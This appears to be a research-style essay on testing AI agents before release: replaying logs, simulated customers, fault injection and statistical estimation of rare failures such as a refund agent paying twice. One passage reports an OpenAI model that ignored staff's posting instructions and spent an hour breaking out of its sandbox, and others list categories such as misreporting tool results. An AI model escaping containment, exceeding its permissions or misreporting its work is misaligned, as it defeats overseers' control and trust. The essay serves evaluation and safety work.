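Few people outside an AI company can see its logs. To test whether outsiders could still use the method, OpenAI's researchers tried it on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's creators had offered users free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their chats.

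The researchers replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts from these replays were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

That is better than one might expect from old chats with much weaker models. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, added two more OpenAI models and found that WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one. None of the original conversations could have contained this behaviour, but they only had to give the new model an occasion for it.

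Some forecasts missed by much more than the average. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the forecasts were between about 11 times too low and 11 times too high. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories they thought most relevant to agents, such as promising background work or misreporting tool results, than in the rest. A few extreme cases probably account for much of that figure, because the average error across all eight misalignment categories, including those six, was only a factor of 3.6.

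WildChat was unlikely to do well here. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and in 3% the user sends only a single greeting. A shop testing a refund agent would find people asking how to write a complaint, but no order records or payment tools.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, and several of the categories depend on it. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error in the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a guess as a certainty.

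Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, and had GPT-5.4 flag anything it classified as misaligned. Eleven of the models had also been through Petri, Anthropic's system for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two methods ranked those eleven in almost the same order. Sheahan and Carroll see two possible explanations and don't know which is right. Behaviour in ordinary chats may predict behaviour when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults. If the second explanation is right, the agreement is weak evidence about rare and serious failures.

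OpenAI's staff did all of this work, and outsiders can't repeat the main study without ChatGPT's logs. The nearest independent work is the Nubank study, in which Alcobaça and colleagues compared 1,000 real conversations from each of four versions of a customer-service agent with 250 simulated ones. They used simulated customers instead of replaying prefixes, so their results neither confirm nor contradict OpenAI's.

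### Rare failures, new tools and new users

At the scale of its experiments, OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. By the rule of three, a team would need 600,000 messages to have a 95% chance of seeing behaviour at that rate even once.

The refund shop would collect that many sessions in 12 days, so it might run short of money for computing before it ran short of prefixes. It could instead replay each prefix several times, which would help reveal mistakes that the candidate makes only occasionally in a familiar situation but wouldn't add new situations. If no recent customer paid in two currencies, replaying the log a hundred times wouldn't test a two-currency refund. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the prefixes most likely to cause trouble and then correcting for the bias, but this also requires suitable prefixes.

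A new tool causes a different problem, because the tool simulator has no past replies from it to imitate. If the shop lets the candidate order replacements, the team can still make that tool available during a replay and see whether the candidate uses it when a customer asks for a refund. New users also make requests that aren't in the log. If the shop starts selling to businesses, its old conversations won't include anyone trying to return 200 kettles on one invoice.

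A candidate can also get into new situations by being more capable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work unaided for long periods, which the company was trying out internally. Staff asked it to improve a public benchmark and post the results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit results on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to keep it off the internet. Earlier models had given up sooner, so their logs contained no examples of what an agent might do after an hour of trying to get out.

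OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this kind of behaviour. The company paused access to the model, built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. It then replayed a small set of the sessions in which the model had misbehaved, and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more. OpenAI could run this check only because it already had sessions containing the failures.

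## Simulated users, tools and situations

When the log has no example of a situation, the shop's engineers have to build one. They usually simulate the customer with a language model, called a user simulator, that has written instructions about what the customer wants and knows.

### One invented refund from start to finish

The engineers start with the agent's instructions, its tools and the shop's policies, and list what can vary between requests. Customers can pay by card, voucher or both. The payment tool can accept a request, refuse it, or time out before or after paying. Coverage criteria (rules for what a test suite must exercise) help the team choose among the combinations. Suppose the team picks the broken $60 kettle again, with $40 paid by card and $20 by voucher, and has the payment tool time out after paying.

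The same order could come from different kinds of customers. One has the order number ready and asks politely. Another has forgotten about the voucher, can only give an email address, and is in a hurry. The team chooses the second customer and tells the simulator to hold back each fact until the agent asks for it.

To inject the fault, the engineers replace the payment tool with a stand-in. When the agent first requests a payment, the stand-in records it in a test database but returns a timeout instead of a confirmation.

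When the conversation runs, the agent asks for the order number, accepts the email address instead, finds the order and looks up the refund policy. It sends $40 to the card, but the call times out. The agent should check the payment history before trying again, but it just repeats the call. It gets a confirmation, credits $20 to the voucher and tells the customer that the $60 is on its way.

Before the run, the team wrote down the correct end state as one card refund of $40 and one voucher credit of $20. The test database now holds two card refunds, so the agent has paid out $100 and fails the test. Nothing in the customer's side of the conversation shows the error.

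Many published results on simulated users come from τ-bench, a public benchmark of customer-service tasks that works in much the same way. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) explains that a run passes only if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome and the agent's messages contain all the information the task calls for. A program can check both without a judge. But an agent that responded to the timeout by passing the case to a member of staff would fail, although the shop might prefer that response.

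People who talk to the agent often disagree with such checks. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had people play the τ-bench customers and then rate how the runs went. The participants considered 70.6% of the failed runs successful, and 33% of the passed runs unsuccessful or only partly successful. The database check may still be right in these cases, because a customer can be content with an outcome that breaks the shop's rules, as the first kettle customer was. But a team would be wise to read some of the failed runs, and to accept more than one correct end state where the policy allows it.

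### Inventing cases

The easiest way to get unusual situations is to ask a language model for them, as Apple's *Agent Seer* does using tool specifications. Many of the results are useless. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) points out that a plausible request may need a tool the agent doesn't have, a value the tool won't accept, or data that isn't there.

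Their method builds a working sequence of tool calls first, then writes requests to match it. A language model sorts the available tools by the kind of job they do, such as finding a record or analysing data, and drafts an abstract plan of one to six such jobs. A search program fills in the plan with specific tools so that earlier steps supply the inputs later ones need. The system then runs the sequence on real or cached data. If every call works and a model judges the sequence coherent, the model writes three requests that the sequence would answer, ranging from explicit to vague.

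The researchers got 2,587 valid traces from 676 plans and rejected 616, a success rate of 80.8%. They report a 15% rate for Toucan, an earlier method that generates the request directly. The valid traces gave 7,761 requests, but a tester should count these as 2,587 situations, each worded three ways.

Ouajdi and colleagues designed the method to produce training data, and it has gaps as a source of tests. It discards any sequence in which a tool call fails, so it would never produce the payment timeout. The model that drafted a plan also validated the result, and another model scored the requests for realism, with no human check. A sequence that runs may also be one that no customer would ever need. More generally, a model asked for unusual cases will tend to produce ones people have already written about, and may miss the oddities of one shop's database.

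### Recombining real traces

The shop could instead combine the two-currency order from one real session with the impatience of a customer in another. Both have then occurred at least once, even if never together.

*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) automates the customer's half of this. Its system, CUE, condenses a recorded session into a list of numbers describing how the user behaved and wrote, then turns that list into instructions for a simulator. A tester can apply those instructions to a task, or draw new sets of numbers that resemble the recorded ones to simulate customers who weren't in the recordings.

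Recombination can't supply an ingredient missing from the log, such as a currency the shop has only just started to accept. It can also leave out many of the users who are in the log. On a collection of casual conversations, 81% of CUE's simulated users wrote in a style close to that of some real user, the highest share of any method tested. But only 69% of the real users had a simulated user that close to them, compared with 80% and 78% for two rival methods. Simulated customers can be believable without covering the whole range of real customers, and testing the long tail depends on that coverage.

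### Breaking things on purpose

A tester who injects faults deliberately causes something that could go wrong. The fault can be in a tool's reply, like the timeout, or in the material the agent relies on. In *TRACE*, Zhao, Misra and Pandey (2026) planted faults in 23 files containing an imaginary company's procedures, reference documents, database contents and tool descriptions. The six types of fault included outdated procedures, missing facts and searches that fail because the user says "guard" where the document says "security". The researchers produced 60 traces with a failure and 15 without, as material for a system that diagnoses failures.

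In one scenario, a company's procurement office must review invoices for professional services above $50,000. The company lowers this threshold to $25,000, but nobody updates the agent's written procedure. When a clerk asks about a $45,000 invoice, the agent follows the old procedure. Its five tool calls all succeed, but it ignores a database field showing that procurement approval is pending and advises the clerk to use the standard process. An internal audit later flags the payment. The failure is silent, like the voucher mistake, but the testers know where it began because they planted the cause.

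Zhao and colleagues ran five checks on their traces:

- Each tool output is an exact copy of the file it came from.
- The planted mistake is at the stated place in that file.
- Labels match the list of faults, and any complaint they quote appears in the conversation.
- The step marked as the cause is the first to retrieve the faulty text.
- The shares of blame assigned to the steps add up to one.

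All 75 traces passed. The checks are good evidence that the answer key fits the traces, but they don't test whether a real agent would act this way or a real clerk would complain so clearly. The complaints may be clearer than real ones, since a model asked in one line whether the user was dissatisfied classified every trace correctly. In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic's engineers initially couldn't tell reports of real bugs from ordinary complaints.

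Fault injection can only test for faults that somebody has thought of. It also does little to expose failures that happen when nothing is broken. For example, the agent that sent all $60 to the card had working tools and a correct policy.

### How simulated customers differ from real ones

All three approaches usually need someone to play the customer, and language models play customers who are unusually easy to deal with. The largest comparison is the one by Zhou and colleagues, who had 451 people and 31 simulators attempt the same 165 τ-bench tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The figures for one of the simulators, the older model GPT-4o, were:

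| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain polite phrases | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tend to give information before the agent asks for it. A person might write only that they need help with a return, while a simulator supplies a name, an email address, an order number and a date in its first message. The agent then never has to work out what to ask. When something goes wrong, simulators often try another way to complete the task, whereas people complain.

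Zhou and colleagues scored each simulator out of 100 for how closely it resembled people, combining behaviour, task success and opinions of the agent. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models weren't reliably better at imitating users.

How much simulated users talk can be off by a much larger factor. In the interactive visual worlds of *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), simulated users spoke 16.10 times per 100 time steps, while people spoke 0.39 times.

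Newer simulators have subtler faults. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined 1,777 conversations from WildChat, a public chat collection, in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a user's belief. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A simulator based on GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

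Luna reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. It disputed 16% of the endorsements that a judge considered correct and 58% of those the judge considered incorrect, sometimes arguing against the belief it was supposed to hold. This could hide failures by the refund agent. A customer who has forgotten the voucher would accept $60 on the card without comment, but a simulator that spots the mistake might object and give the agent a chance to correct it.

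Some current models don't have this fault. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 varied their replies between challenges and endorsements about as much as real users did, although both pushed back far too often overall. Huang used language models to label the replies, and ordinary chats may differ from conversations with an agent that uses tools. Still, simulators differ enough that it makes sense to check each one separately.

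### Customers who give up

Participants in these studies were mostly role-playing as well. Someone paid to return an imaginary kettle can get annoyed, but has no money of their own at stake. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) avoids this problem by using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a confirmed payment.

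Chen gave a simulator the beginning of a real conversation, had it write the customer's next message, and compared that message with the real one. For customers who eventually bought, the simulator was nearly right about how close they were to a purchase. Customers who didn't buy showed resistance in 25.1% of their real messages but only 13.5% of the simulated ones. They seemed to be weighing up a purchase in 21.9% of the real messages and 40.1% of the simulated ones.

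Telling the simulator that it could be bored, impatient or uninterested corrected the average, but it made the simulated buyers too reluctant and left the difference in error between buyers and non-buyers almost unchanged. The study covers one service in one country, and people asking for their own money back are presumably more persistent than people hearing a sales pitch. But some refund customers give up, and τ-bench's standard simulator can't, because its instructions allow it to stop only when it has achieved its goal. A test with this simulator can't measure how many customers would give up because of an agent's questions.

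### What this does to measured success

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent succeeded with 63.6% of the human customers and with up to 77.8% of the simulated ones, depending on the simulator. Its failure rate was therefore about 40% lower with the most lenient simulator than with humans. Most general-purpose models used as simulators overstated the agent's success rate. Four models trained to imitate users or human conversation produced lower success rates than the human customers did, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions rather than to greater realism.

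The choice of simulator alone can change an agent's measured success rate. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on 115 retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team that upgraded its simulator and its agent at the same time could easily mistake a nine-point gain caused by the simulator for an improvement in the agent.

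The same researchers recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to attempt 18 of the retail tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, defined by how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs, so the simulated success rate averaged 50% by design. The agent's success rate with American participants was close to this, at 45.2%, because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. It succeeded with only 39.0% of American participants on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, but with 30.8% on tasks where it had failed every simulated run.

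Part of that last gap is probably luck. An agent that passes a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row, so some of the tasks in the hardest group may have been easier than they looked. Luck can't explain the differences between groups of people, who attempted tasks from the same set. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated average of 50% was about right for the first group and more than ten points too high for the second.

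The reasons for failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with humans. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users but 24.5% of those with humans. Users alone caused 62.2% of the failures with humans, for example by misunderstanding the task or completing only part of it. A team that relied on simulation would spend its time fixing wrong tool calls, when many of its customers' problems would arise because the agent couldn't handle a vague or mistaken request.

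### Making simulators more human

Researchers have tried to make simulators more lifelike, with mixed results. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more human, but the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the simulator became worse at predicting the agent's success with people. Seshadri and colleagues got better results with narrower instructions, such as limiting politeness, which reduced the error for some of the groups their simulator had represented worst.

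Kantharuban and Mueller, who reused the human conversations collected by Zhou and colleagues, found that simulated users who sounded more human did not necessarily produce a more accurate success rate. With GPT-5.4 Mini as the simulator, the personas that scored best on two tests of naturalness missed the real success rate by 22 percentage points, while the same model with no persona missed it by 9. CUE's personas reduced the error from 21 points to 12 with one model, made little difference with another and increased it with a third. A team that wants a trustworthy success rate therefore has to compare the simulated rate with the real one, rather than rely on how convincing the conversations are.

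Zhou and colleagues recommend testing broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the conclusions hold. This is sensible, particularly because their main comparison, like those of Seshadri and of Kantharuban and Mueller, used a single agent. None of the three studies shows whether simulator results predict which of two agents will do better with real people, and a team deciding on a release often wants to know this.

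### From a possible failure to a failure rate

Even a perfect simulator wouldn't give the team a production failure rate. Suppose the engineers run the timeout scenario 100 times and the agent pays twice in 30 of them. They have learned that the agent pays twice in roughly 30% of cases like this one, but not how often the real payment tool times out after paying. The shop should expect 1.5 double payments a day if that happens in one session in 10,000, and 15 if it happens in one session in 1,000.

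The overall pass rate of a generated test suite has the same defect. If an agent fails 40 of 500 invented cases, its failure rate is 8%, but the team could halve that rate by adding 500 easy cases that the agent passes. To estimate the failure rate in real use, the team has to weight each situation by how often it occurs, and it has to get those frequencies from a log, the payment provider's records or someone's judgement.

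Defenders of generated tests argue that some situations will never be in the log before release, so a team can either create them or release the agent without having seen it face them. This argument doesn't depend on rates. Real use might produce the timeout only once in 10,000 sessions, while an engineer can produce 100 examples in an afternoon, before any customer has lost or gained money. Some developers now evaluate simulators partly on how well they test rare situations. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) includes a test of how well simulated callers expose a customer-service agent's weaknesses in rare business situations.

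This argument is strong for faults in tools and documents. The double payment depends on how the agent handles a timeout, so it is just as serious even if the simulated customer was implausibly polite. The engineers need only confirm that the real payment tool can behave like the stand-in. The argument is much weaker for failures that depend on the customer, because the evidence shows that simulators misrepresent how customers withhold information, accept a mistake, or lose patience and leave.

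A failure found this way is also more informative than a pass. One double payment is enough to justify a fix. A hundred clean runs put an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, but only for that order, fault and simulated customer. They provide no evidence about a customer who closes the chat after the timeout and starts again in a new agent session, unless that customer is simulated too.

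## Estimating failure rates too low to observe directly

By the rule of three, the shop would need about 30 million realistic runs for a good chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million sessions. Researchers have developed several ways to estimate very low failure rates from a few hundred or a few thousand runs. Some make failures artificially common and then correct the estimate to account for this. Others work up to a severe failure through milder ones, or measure how close a model comes to failing and extrapolate. The best method for a team depends on why the failure is rare.

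### Rare requests and rare answers

The refund agent might fail in one session in 10,000 because one request in 10,000 is unusual, perhaps an order paid in two currencies, and the agent always mishandles it. It could also fail at that rate on ordinary requests, because a model's output varies from run to run. The agent might refund a broken kettle correctly 9,999 times, then issue the refund twice on the next attempt.

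Both possibilities fit into one formula. If request x makes up a share p(x) of use, and the agent fails on it with probability e(x), then:

failure rate = the sum of p(x) × e(x) over all requests

Researchers at Anthropic call e(x) the elicitation probability. The two-currency order has a tiny p(x) and an e(x) close to 1, while the kettle request has a large p(x) and a tiny e(x). Running the kettle request a million times would never reveal the two-currency failure. Replaying every logged conversation once, as in deployment simulation, could reveal either failure but gives almost no information about e(x) for any single request.

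Many tests try each prompt only once or a few times, so they miss many failures that a prompt triggers only rarely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

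The overall failure rate can look stable even when a few tries per prompt miss many failures. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) ran 5,694 prompts through Qwen 2.5 7B, five times each and then 150 times each. The share of unsafe responses hardly changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%. But 790 of the 4,923 prompts that had produced no unsafe response in five tries produced at least one in 150. A prompt that elicits a failure 1% of the time has a 5% chance of showing one in five tries and a 78% chance in 150.

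A team that can't run every prompt 150 times can choose which prompts to repeat. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program on the results of the first five tries and used it to rank the prompts that hadn't failed yet. The top tenth contained a quarter of the 790 hidden failures. Choosing the prompts most similar in meaning to ones that had already failed worked almost as well.

### Importance sampling

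Importance sampling is an old statistical method for estimating the probability of rare events. In the recent work on language models, it mostly addresses unusual outputs to a fixed prompt. The tester runs an altered version of the model that fails much more often, then gives each run a weight to correct for the alteration:

estimated failure rate = (1/k) × the sum of h(y) × p(y)/q(y) over k runs

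Here y is the output of one run, and h(y) is 1 if y is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The probabilities that the original and altered models would produce y are p(y) and q(y), respectively. If the altered model produces a failing output 2,000 times as often as the original does, that output counts as 1/2,000 of a failure.

Suppose the refund agent pays twice in one kettle session in 10,000, and the altered version does so in 20% of them. In 500 runs, the altered version pays twice about 100 times. If the alteration makes all these failures more likely by the same factor, each has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct rate. In 500 runs, the original agent would almost certainly not have paid twice at all, giving an estimate of zero.

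The judge must be very accurate because sound runs have far larger weights than failures. In this example, sound runs have an average weight of about 1.25, so wrongly marking one as a failure would typically add 0.0025 to the estimate, which is 25 times the true rate.

The estimate is unbiased (right on average over many repetitions) if the altered model can produce every failure that the original can. Any single estimate may still be far off unless the altered model fails often and makes every kind of failing run more likely by roughly the same factor.

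Angell and colleagues created altered versions of their five models, choosing the settings that made the importance weights vary least on a tenth of the prompts. They then estimated each prompt's elicitation probability from 1,000 runs of the altered models. These estimates generally agreed with the share of failures in 10,000 ordinary runs. The researchers report that importance sampling matched direct counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

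The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures. If a prompt fails once in 10,000 runs on average, a sample of 10,000 ordinary runs will contain no failures 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues left out the prompts for which direct counting found no failures, so their comparison provides little evidence about whether the method would have been accurate for those prompts.

They also found that the failure rate for one prompt can't substitute for the failure rate in use. They had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. A team that estimated the double-payment rate for one polite kettle request would know little about the rate when a customer worded the same request differently.

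### Later variants

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (May 2026), Pernice and Aranguri combined a safety-trained model with a less safe version of it to create a series of intermediate models. They measured how often these models complied with a harmful request, where compliance was common enough to count. The logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line towards the safe model, so they extended the line to estimate that model's rate. The saving of up to 30 times in rollouts is for sorting prompts by whether the model would comply at least once in 100,000 tries. It doesn't measure how accurately the method estimates a rate.

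Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) developed the idea further in October in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They studied Qwen3-8B before and after training to write secure code. One failure was comparing two secret tokens with a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. ALE gradually reverses the effect of the training until failures are common, then runs one of the resulting versions 1,024 times. The failures in that batch give both a failure rate and a slope. The slope comes from the probabilities the model assigned to each failing output, which show how quickly that output would become rarer as the training's effect returned.

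Suppose 12% of the batch fails, and the slope implies that the failure rate falls by a factor of four with each step back towards the trained model. If the trained model is 5.5 steps away, its failure rate should be 0.12/4^5.5, or about 1 in 17,000. A small error in the slope compounds with each step, so if the factor is really five, the rate is about 1 in 58,000.

Of ALE's 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates found by direct counting, which were as low as a few in 100,000. That is good accuracy for about a thousand labelled runs per batch. On very short pieces of code, a version of importance sampling was typically more accurate, with a median error of a factor of 1.19 against ALE's 1.36, but it needed about four times as many labelled runs.

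In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probabilities of much rarer events. They trained the failure-prone model specifically for importance sampling, with a penalty for diverging too far from the original model. In most of their tests, they estimated the probability that a particular word would appear in an output of 10 to 50 tokens. They could calculate that probability accurately by other means, which let them check estimates as low as one in a billion.

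For 50-token outputs from GPT-2 Small and words with a probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 runs to come within a factor of ten of the true value 95% of the time, while direct counting would have needed about 92 million. Even including the training of the failure-prone model, the method used about 950 times less computing than direct counting, and the saving stayed above a factor of 800 at every level of accuracy the researchers plotted.

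The efficiency gains were much smaller for events with several parts. For three words that had to appear in any order, with a combined probability of about 1 in 270,000, the method was 11 times as efficient as simply counting. For less rare combinations, it was less efficient than counting. The gains were smaller partly because these events were more common, but Yang and colleagues also found that the weights were harder to control when an event's parts could occur in many orders. Agent failures usually have several parts, such as a timeout, a repeated call and a reassuring message to the customer.

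Training also needs a signal that shows whether the model is getting closer to the event. If the event is a word, the signal can be that word's probability. For an agent that deletes important data after gaining permissions it shouldn't have, Yang and colleagues suggest tracking a necessary part of the failure, such as issuing a delete command. The refund shop could use the probability of a second payment call. Yang and colleagues tried an imperfect signal only in preliminary experiments, where errors grew as the signal became less closely tied to the event.

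### Why long runs strain importance sampling

The weight of a run is the product of one ratio per step, so small differences between the original and altered models compound as the run gets longer.

Suppose the logarithm of each step's ratio has a variance of 0.05, so the original and altered models typically differ by about a quarter in the probability they give to the chosen step. If the steps are independent, their variances add up, so the logarithm of a 200-step run's weight has a variance of 200 × 0.05 = 10. A sum of many independent terms is roughly normal, so the weights are roughly log-normal, and a few very large weights dominate the total.

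Statisticians measure the damage with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted runs that would give as much information. For n runs it is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For log-normal weights, that works out on average at about n/e^v, where v is the variance of the logarithm:

| Steps in a run | Variance of the log-weight | What a million runs are worth |
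|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 368,000 runs |
| 100 | 5 | 6,700 runs |
| 200 | 10 | 45 runs |
| 300 | 15 | Less than one run |

The figure of 0.05 is illustrative, and a carefully chosen altered model can keep it lower. Only steps that the altered model takes contribute to the weight. The customer's messages and the tools' replies cancel out, as long as the customer and tools would respond to the same conversation in the same way whichever model was running. The team could therefore let the original agent handle most of the session and use the altered one only for the turn after a payment timeout. Angell and colleagues do something similar within a single answer by switching back to the original model partway through. This helps only if the team knows roughly where in the session the failure begins.

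### Subset simulation

Subset simulation, which engineers devised to estimate small failure probabilities, mainly addresses unusual inputs. It replaces one very rare event with a chain of increasingly severe events, each fairly common among the cases that got as far as the one before. If F₁ is a mild event, F₂ a more severe one and so on up to the failure Fₘ, then:

P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(Fₘ given Fₘ₋₁)

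Suppose the shop wants to know how often a request makes its agent write 20,000 tokens before it stops, which would be slow and expensive. The team runs 200 random requests and keeps the 20 with the longest answers, all over 600 tokens. Software then makes small random changes to those 20 requests, keeping a change only if the answer is still over 600 tokens. It also chooses the changes so that common kinds of request stay common. It continues until there are 200 requests again, all with answers in the longest tenth. The team keeps the 20 with the longest answers and repeats the process with a higher threshold.

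After four completed levels, suppose that 40 of the latest 200 requests lead to at least 20,000 tokens. Each level kept a tenth of the requests, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 40/200 = 0.00002, or one request in 50,000. The team has used 920 runs, with 200 at the start and 180 new ones for each of the four levels after that. Seeing 40 such failures in ordinary runs would take about two million of them. The 40 failures are less informative than 40 independent ones, because many will be variations on the same few requests.

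*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., September 2026) applied this method to language models in a system called RARETRAP. Making a small change to a request is difficult because text doesn't vary smoothly, so RARETRAP starts from 200 random numbers and uses the vocabulary of a small helper model to turn them into a string of 40 tokens. A slight change to the numbers then changes some of the tokens. The researchers measured severity by how long or how repetitive the response was.

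RARETRAP needs no access to the model's weights, so it also works on commercial models. Using 3,700 runs and three completed levels, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of producing a response of at least 20,000 tokens. For GPT-5.4 at its highest setting, the estimate was about 1 in 76. In four set-ups where Eshra and colleagues also sampled directly, the average of five RARETRAP estimates was within the margin of error of the direct result. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those checks covered.

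The strings of tokens needn't resemble anything a person would type. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of those sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the start. Switching the helper model could change the estimate for the same target model by as much as a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn that their probabilities should be read as a way to compare models on the same inputs, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". To estimate the failure rate for its own customers, the shop would need a generator that produced realistic requests in realistic proportions.

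It would also need a severity score with intermediate values. Length works well because 600 tokens is partway to 20,000. The voucher mistake has no intermediate values, since the agent either returns the $20 to the voucher or doesn't. If nearly every session scores zero, there is no distinct worst tenth to keep.

The shop could still apply the same multiplication to a chain of events it chooses by hand. In the simulated timeouts described earlier, the agent repeated the payment about 30% of the time. If such a timeout happens in one session in 10,000, and the payment provider fails to block 10% of the repeats, customers would receive a double payment in 3 sessions in a million. The team has to measure each probability in cases where the earlier events have already happened. If the provider's duplicate check tends to fail when the payment tool does, a 10% figure measured on normal days would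 be much too low.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses multilevel splitting, a close relative of subset simulation, to estimate how often random inputs would make a very small model choose a particular next token. The probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion. This version of the method searches the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) instead of the text itself. Earlier importance sampling methods that searched for unusual inputs often found no example of the rarest events and estimated their probability as zero.

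The best method depended on how Parulekar and Liu scored the errors. Their own method did better in two of three models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. Another method, which tended to overestimate, could do better when underestimates counted for much more. A team deciding whether to release an agent might sensibly prefer that second method, because an estimate that is ten times too low could lead the team to release a dangerous agent.

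### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

In February 2025, Anthropic researchers proposed a way to forecast failures from tests in which none occurred. Even when a model refuses every query in a test, some queries are more likely than others to elicit the failure. The method measures this probability for each query, tracks how quickly the highest probabilities rise as the number of queries grows, and extends that trend to the much larger number of queries expected in deployment.

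The researchers first convert each elicitation probability e into a score, ψ = −log(−log e), which rises as e rises. They then rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It predicts that the highest values from a wide range of distributions will follow one of three patterns. The researchers assumed the pattern called the Gumbel distribution, for which the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is close to a straight line once ψ is high enough:

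log(share of queries above ψ) = aψ + b

In a deployment with n queries, the highest score should be near the level that one query in n exceeds. Setting the share to 1/n gives:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The minus sign in front of b in the published formula doesn't follow from the previous line. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, calculate ψ for the larger n and convert it back into a probability.

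Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 1,000. The logarithm of the probability shrinks by a quarter as the number of queries grows tenfold. Under the formula, it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 0.6%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 2%. A team could learn from 1,000 queries, probably without seeing any failures, that one of the next 100,000 is likely to be fairly dangerous.

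The forecasts can also give the chance of at least one failure in the deployment, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − e) over all the queries.

Anthropic's main experiments tested Claude models of the time with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers compared the Gumbel method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, with a simpler log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

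| Forecast | Queries tested | Queries forecast | Gumbel | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 100–1,000 | 10,000–90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen threshold | 100–1,000 | Up to 100,000 | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1,000 | 10,000–500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

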